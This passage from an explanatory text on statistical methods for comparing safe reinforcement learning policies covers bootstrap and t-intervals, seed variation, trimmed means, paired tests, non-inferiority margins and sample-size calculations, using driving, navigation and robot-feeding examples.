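Tetteh and Fleming used a *bootstrap* to get an interval for the difference. They drew six runs at random from each column, allowing the same run to be drawn more than once, and calculated the difference between the two averages. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which was −3.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

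The CLIP signal may therefore have lowered the catastrophe rate by up to about three points, raised it by up to about two, or had no effect. The data make a large effect in this task unlikely, but they do not show that the two methods are equally safe. A bootstrap also tends to give intervals that are too narrow with only six runs. A standard t-interval from the same twelve rates is wider, from about −3.7 to 2.7 points.

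The policies in this task may differ less than they appear to in the table. With a true rate of 13%, chance alone would give 200-episode tests a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviations of the two columns are about 2.0 and 2.8 points.

### When the next run reverses the result

Policies varied much more in the study's hardest road-driving setting, which has dense traffic and a large map. Tetteh and Fleming trained each method ten times there and tested every policy for 50 episodes. The catastrophe rates of the PPO-Lagrangian policies ranged from 14% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Chance differences between episodes would produce a standard deviation of only 6 or 7 points.

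Training only with seed 456 would have suggested that CLIP cut catastrophes from 60% to 18%, while training only with seed 789 would have suggested that it raised them from 14% to 40%. Running more test episodes would not have resolved this contradiction.

Over all ten runs, the catastrophe rate was 31.6% with PPO-Lagrangian and 19.4% with CLIP, and the interval for the difference, −21.8 to −3.2 points, excludes zero. But the researchers also trained five more policies with the same CLIP settings, and these had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%. With that group, the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian would have been 4 points instead of 12. Tetteh and Fleming therefore treat the direction of the effect as detectable but its size as imprecise.

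The lower rate may also come partly from cars that hardly drove. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it. These episodes came mostly from two of the ten runs.

Three runs per method, a common number in this field, can't provide strong evidence even when all the runs agree. An exact permutation test calculates how often a random division of the runs into two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can be divided into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways, and the smallest p-value is 0.004. In the easiest driving setting, CLIP increased the catastrophe rate with all three seeds, from 14.0% to 32.7% on average. The bootstrap interval excluded zero, but the p-value from an exact test could not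 have been below 0.05.

### Averages that leave out the worst runs

A few failed runs can change a method's average. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) trained 13 methods with ten seeds each. The agent had to cross one, two or three rooms to reach a goal. Each step in a forbidden area counted as 1 toward a limit of 5 per episode.

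In three rooms, the TRPO-Lagrangian runs reached the goal an average of about 1,900 times in 500,000 training steps, but a quarter of the runs reached it at most about once and another quarter reached it more than 4,000 times.

The researchers therefore report the *interquartile mean*, the average of roughly the middle half of the runs. Like the median, it changes little if one run gets stuck in a corner, so it is useful for comparing typical performance from a small number of runs. The next table shows how using it changes the reported cost at the end of training in three rooms. SafeDSR, the researchers' own method, separately learns where the agent is likely to go and the cost of each place.

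| Method | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 21.4 | 49.3 | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 23.8 | 25.6 | 21.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 33.8 | 18.1 | 39.3 |
| SafeDSR | 26.0 | 63.5 | 5.8 |

CPO's interquartile mean cost is well within the limit of 5, but its ordinary mean is 21.4, more than four times the limit. The ten runs have a total cost of 214. If the interquartile mean covers the middle six runs, those six account for only about 8 of that total, so the two worst runs must average about 100 each. These figures use each run's last recorded value, so some of the spread may come from chance in the final episodes.

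Leaving out the worst runs removes the information that matters most for safety. If a manufacturer retrains the policy for each home, one home in five might receive a policy like those from CPO's two worst runs. A safety comparison should therefore include the ordinary mean, the worst run and the share of runs over the limit alongside any trimmed figure.

CPO also had a low trimmed cost, but all ten of its runs ended with a reward of −10, the penalty for wandering for 1,000 steps without reaching the goal. Girstl and colleagues state that only SafeDSR combines high reward with a cost below 5 in the environments with several rooms, but in the three-room environment its cost was above 5 by both averages. They tuned SafeDSR for the study but ran the established methods on default settings, which they acknowledge may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

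The choice of settings can decide which method looks safer. In a racing task, Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian with two groups of settings and seeds, and its average cost was 109 with the first and 11 with the second. Their CLIP method had an average cost of 22, which is about a fifth of the baseline's cost with the first group and twice its cost with the second.

### The same episodes for both policies

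Some episodes are harder than others. If one policy happens to be tested with more people who cough, it will look worse. The remedy is a *paired comparison*, in which both policies face the same episodes. Suppose an unconstrained and a constrained feeding policy each attempt the same 1,000 simulated spoonfuls:

| | Constrained policy breaks the limit | Constrained policy keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained policy breaks the limit | 30 | 50 |
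| Unconstrained policy keeps it | 10 | 910 |

The unconstrained policy violated the safety constraint on 8% of spoonfuls and the constrained policy on 4%. Both were tested on the same 1,000 spoonfuls, and only the 60 on which exactly one policy violated the constraint show which is safer. The constrained policy did better on 50 of those. The 95% interval for the reduction in the violation rate is 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. It would be 1.9 to 6.1 points if the same rates came from two separate samples of 1,000 spoonfuls.

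Pairing requires a simulator that can repeat an episode exactly. The puddle simulator could not restore a chosen starting position, so Tetteh and Fleming compared unpaired episodes there. The road simulator could change the traffic at every restart, so they had to keep the traffic the same and start a new copy of the simulator for each episode.

When two policies are compared using a simulated person, only the starting conditions and the person's characteristics should be the same, because the person's later movements depend on the robot. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CARE* about a robot that carries a load for a walking operator. The operator may slow down, wait or carry on depending on how the robot moves, so their system predicts a separate response to each movement it considers. If one recording of a person were replayed for two feeding policies, the person would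 not flinch from the rougher one.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that adapt to an unfamiliar task by using the record of earlier episodes, without retraining the network. Each test task had 15 deployments, and the researchers paired their tests by whole deployment, giving all the main methods the same cost budget and reward target within each one. They trained each method with three seeds and reported intervals over test tasks.

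In care, each person plays the role of a task. A researcher can check whether a result is likely to hold for new people by bootstrapping over people, drawing them at random and keeping all of each person's episodes. This doesn't capture variation between training runs unless the runs are resampled too. The shaded bands on Kwon and colleagues' learning curves are based on the spread between deployments, so the bands could be narrow even if a fourth seed would give a different result. Their new method, A-Lag, did better than the baseline on average cost with all three seeds in two environments and with two of three seeds in the other three environments.

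### Lower risk without lower success

A sound comparison on a care task uses several training runs of each method and equal tuning effort. The team tests all the policies on the same episodes and calculates the difference in violation rate, constrained minus unconstrained, for each pair of runs. Suppose five pairs give differences of −6, −5, −5, −3 and −1 points. The mean is −4, with a 95% t-interval from −6.5 to −1.5. Because the whole interval is below zero, the test supports the claim that constrained training lowers the violation rate.

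The team has to choose the measure of risk before the test, because the ranking of methods can depend on it. In one task used by Kwon and colleagues, a four-legged robot must keep to a hidden speed limit. A-Lag exceeded its cost budget in 18.4% of episodes and the baseline in 35.6%. But A-Lag's average excess in those episodes was about 12, compared with about 6 for the baseline, so the average excess over all episodes was the same. For force on a person's arm, halving the number of violations may not be an improvement if they are twice as severe.

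Success needs a different kind of test. A non-significant drop in success does not show that the constrained policy is as good as the baseline, because a small test can miss a large drop. In a *non-inferiority* test, the team sets a margin in advance, which is the largest loss of success it would accept. The constrained policy passes only if the whole interval for the difference (constrained minus baseline) lies above minus that margin. The next table assumes a margin of 5 points and success rates of 88% for the constrained policy and 90% for the baseline, with one policy from each method and separate samples of episodes.

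| Episodes per policy | 95% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | −5.5 to 1.5 points | undecided |
| 2,000 | −3.9 to −0.1 points | no worse than the margin |

The smaller test finds no significant difference, but it doesn't rule out a loss of more than 5 percentage points. The larger test shows that the constrained policy is slightly less successful and that the loss is within the margin. If the team could choose the margin after seeing the results, it could pass the smaller test by picking 6 points. A 5-point margin allows up to four or five more failed spoonfuls a day for somebody who eats 90, so the people who depend on the robot should help set the margin.

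Requiring both lower risk and sufficient success prevents a robot from being judged better for doing nothing. A single score that combines the two could hide this failure. It could also hide distress, so distress needs its own average and interval. Ideally, the observers who rate distress don't know which policy is controlling the robot.

A measure of the robot's movement cannot replace those ratings. Liu and colleagues report that their transport robot moved more smoothly than two standard planners, according to an approximate measure of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Smooth movement may well be more comfortable, but even a very precise estimate of jerk would not show whether a person was frightened.

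### Telling 4% from 8%

The number of episodes needed to detect a difference between two violation rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each policy. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that a test of two equally safe policies would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. For rates of 4% and 8%,

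n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) / 0.0016 ≈ 550

| Violation rates | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 4% and 8% | about 550 |
| 4% and 6% | about 1,860 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,320 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

It takes many more episodes to show that a method halves a violation rate when the rate is already low. Small differences also take many episodes to detect. If the true catastrophe rates in the puddle task were 13.2% and 12.7%, detecting the difference would take about 71,000 episodes per method. With the 1,200 that Tetteh and Fleming used, a test would miss a difference smaller than about 2.7 percentage points more than half the time.

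These numbers apply to two fixed policies. To compare the two *methods* in the example at the start of this section, with average rates of 4% and 8%, a team would need about 15 runs of each method with 100 episodes per run, or about 10 runs with 1,000 episodes each. With fewer than nine runs per method, no number of episodes would give 80% power. Pairing the episodes can reduce the number of episodes needed but not the variation between runs. Extra runs take computing time in simulation, and if training involves real people, each run exposes them to another policy that has not yet learned to be gentle.

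### Overlapping intervals and missed limits

Checking whether two policies' separate intervals overlap, as readers often do, can miss a difference between them. Suppose one policy has violations in 40 of 1,000 episodes and the other in 60 of 1,000. The 95% intervals for their rates are about 2.8% to 5.2% and 4.5% to 7.5%, which overlap, but the interval for the *difference* is 0.1 to 3.9 points, which excludes zero. The separate intervals overlap because each includes the full margin for its own error, although the two errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at once.

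An interval for the difference that includes zero does not prove that two policies are equally safe. To show that they are equally safe for practical purposes, researchers have to set a margin in advance and show that the whole interval lies within that margin of zero. The bootstrap interval for the puddle task would have met this standard with a margin of 4 points but not with a margin of 2.

A constrained policy can also be clearly safer than the baseline and still break its limit. In the racing task, unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 291 per episode, CPO 50 and the less favourable version of PPO-Lagrangian 109. Both constrained methods greatly reduced the cost but exceeded the limit of 25. Some of the reduction came from driving less. In a separate test of 1,000 episodes with six methods, including these three, no car completed the first of the course's seven stages. In the puddle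 task, all twelve policies had an average cost above 25, and the lowest was 26.0. Similarly, a feeding robot that lowers the rate of hard contact from 8% to 4% still exceeds a limit of 1%. Showing that a robot meets the limit requires a separate bound on its own violation rate.
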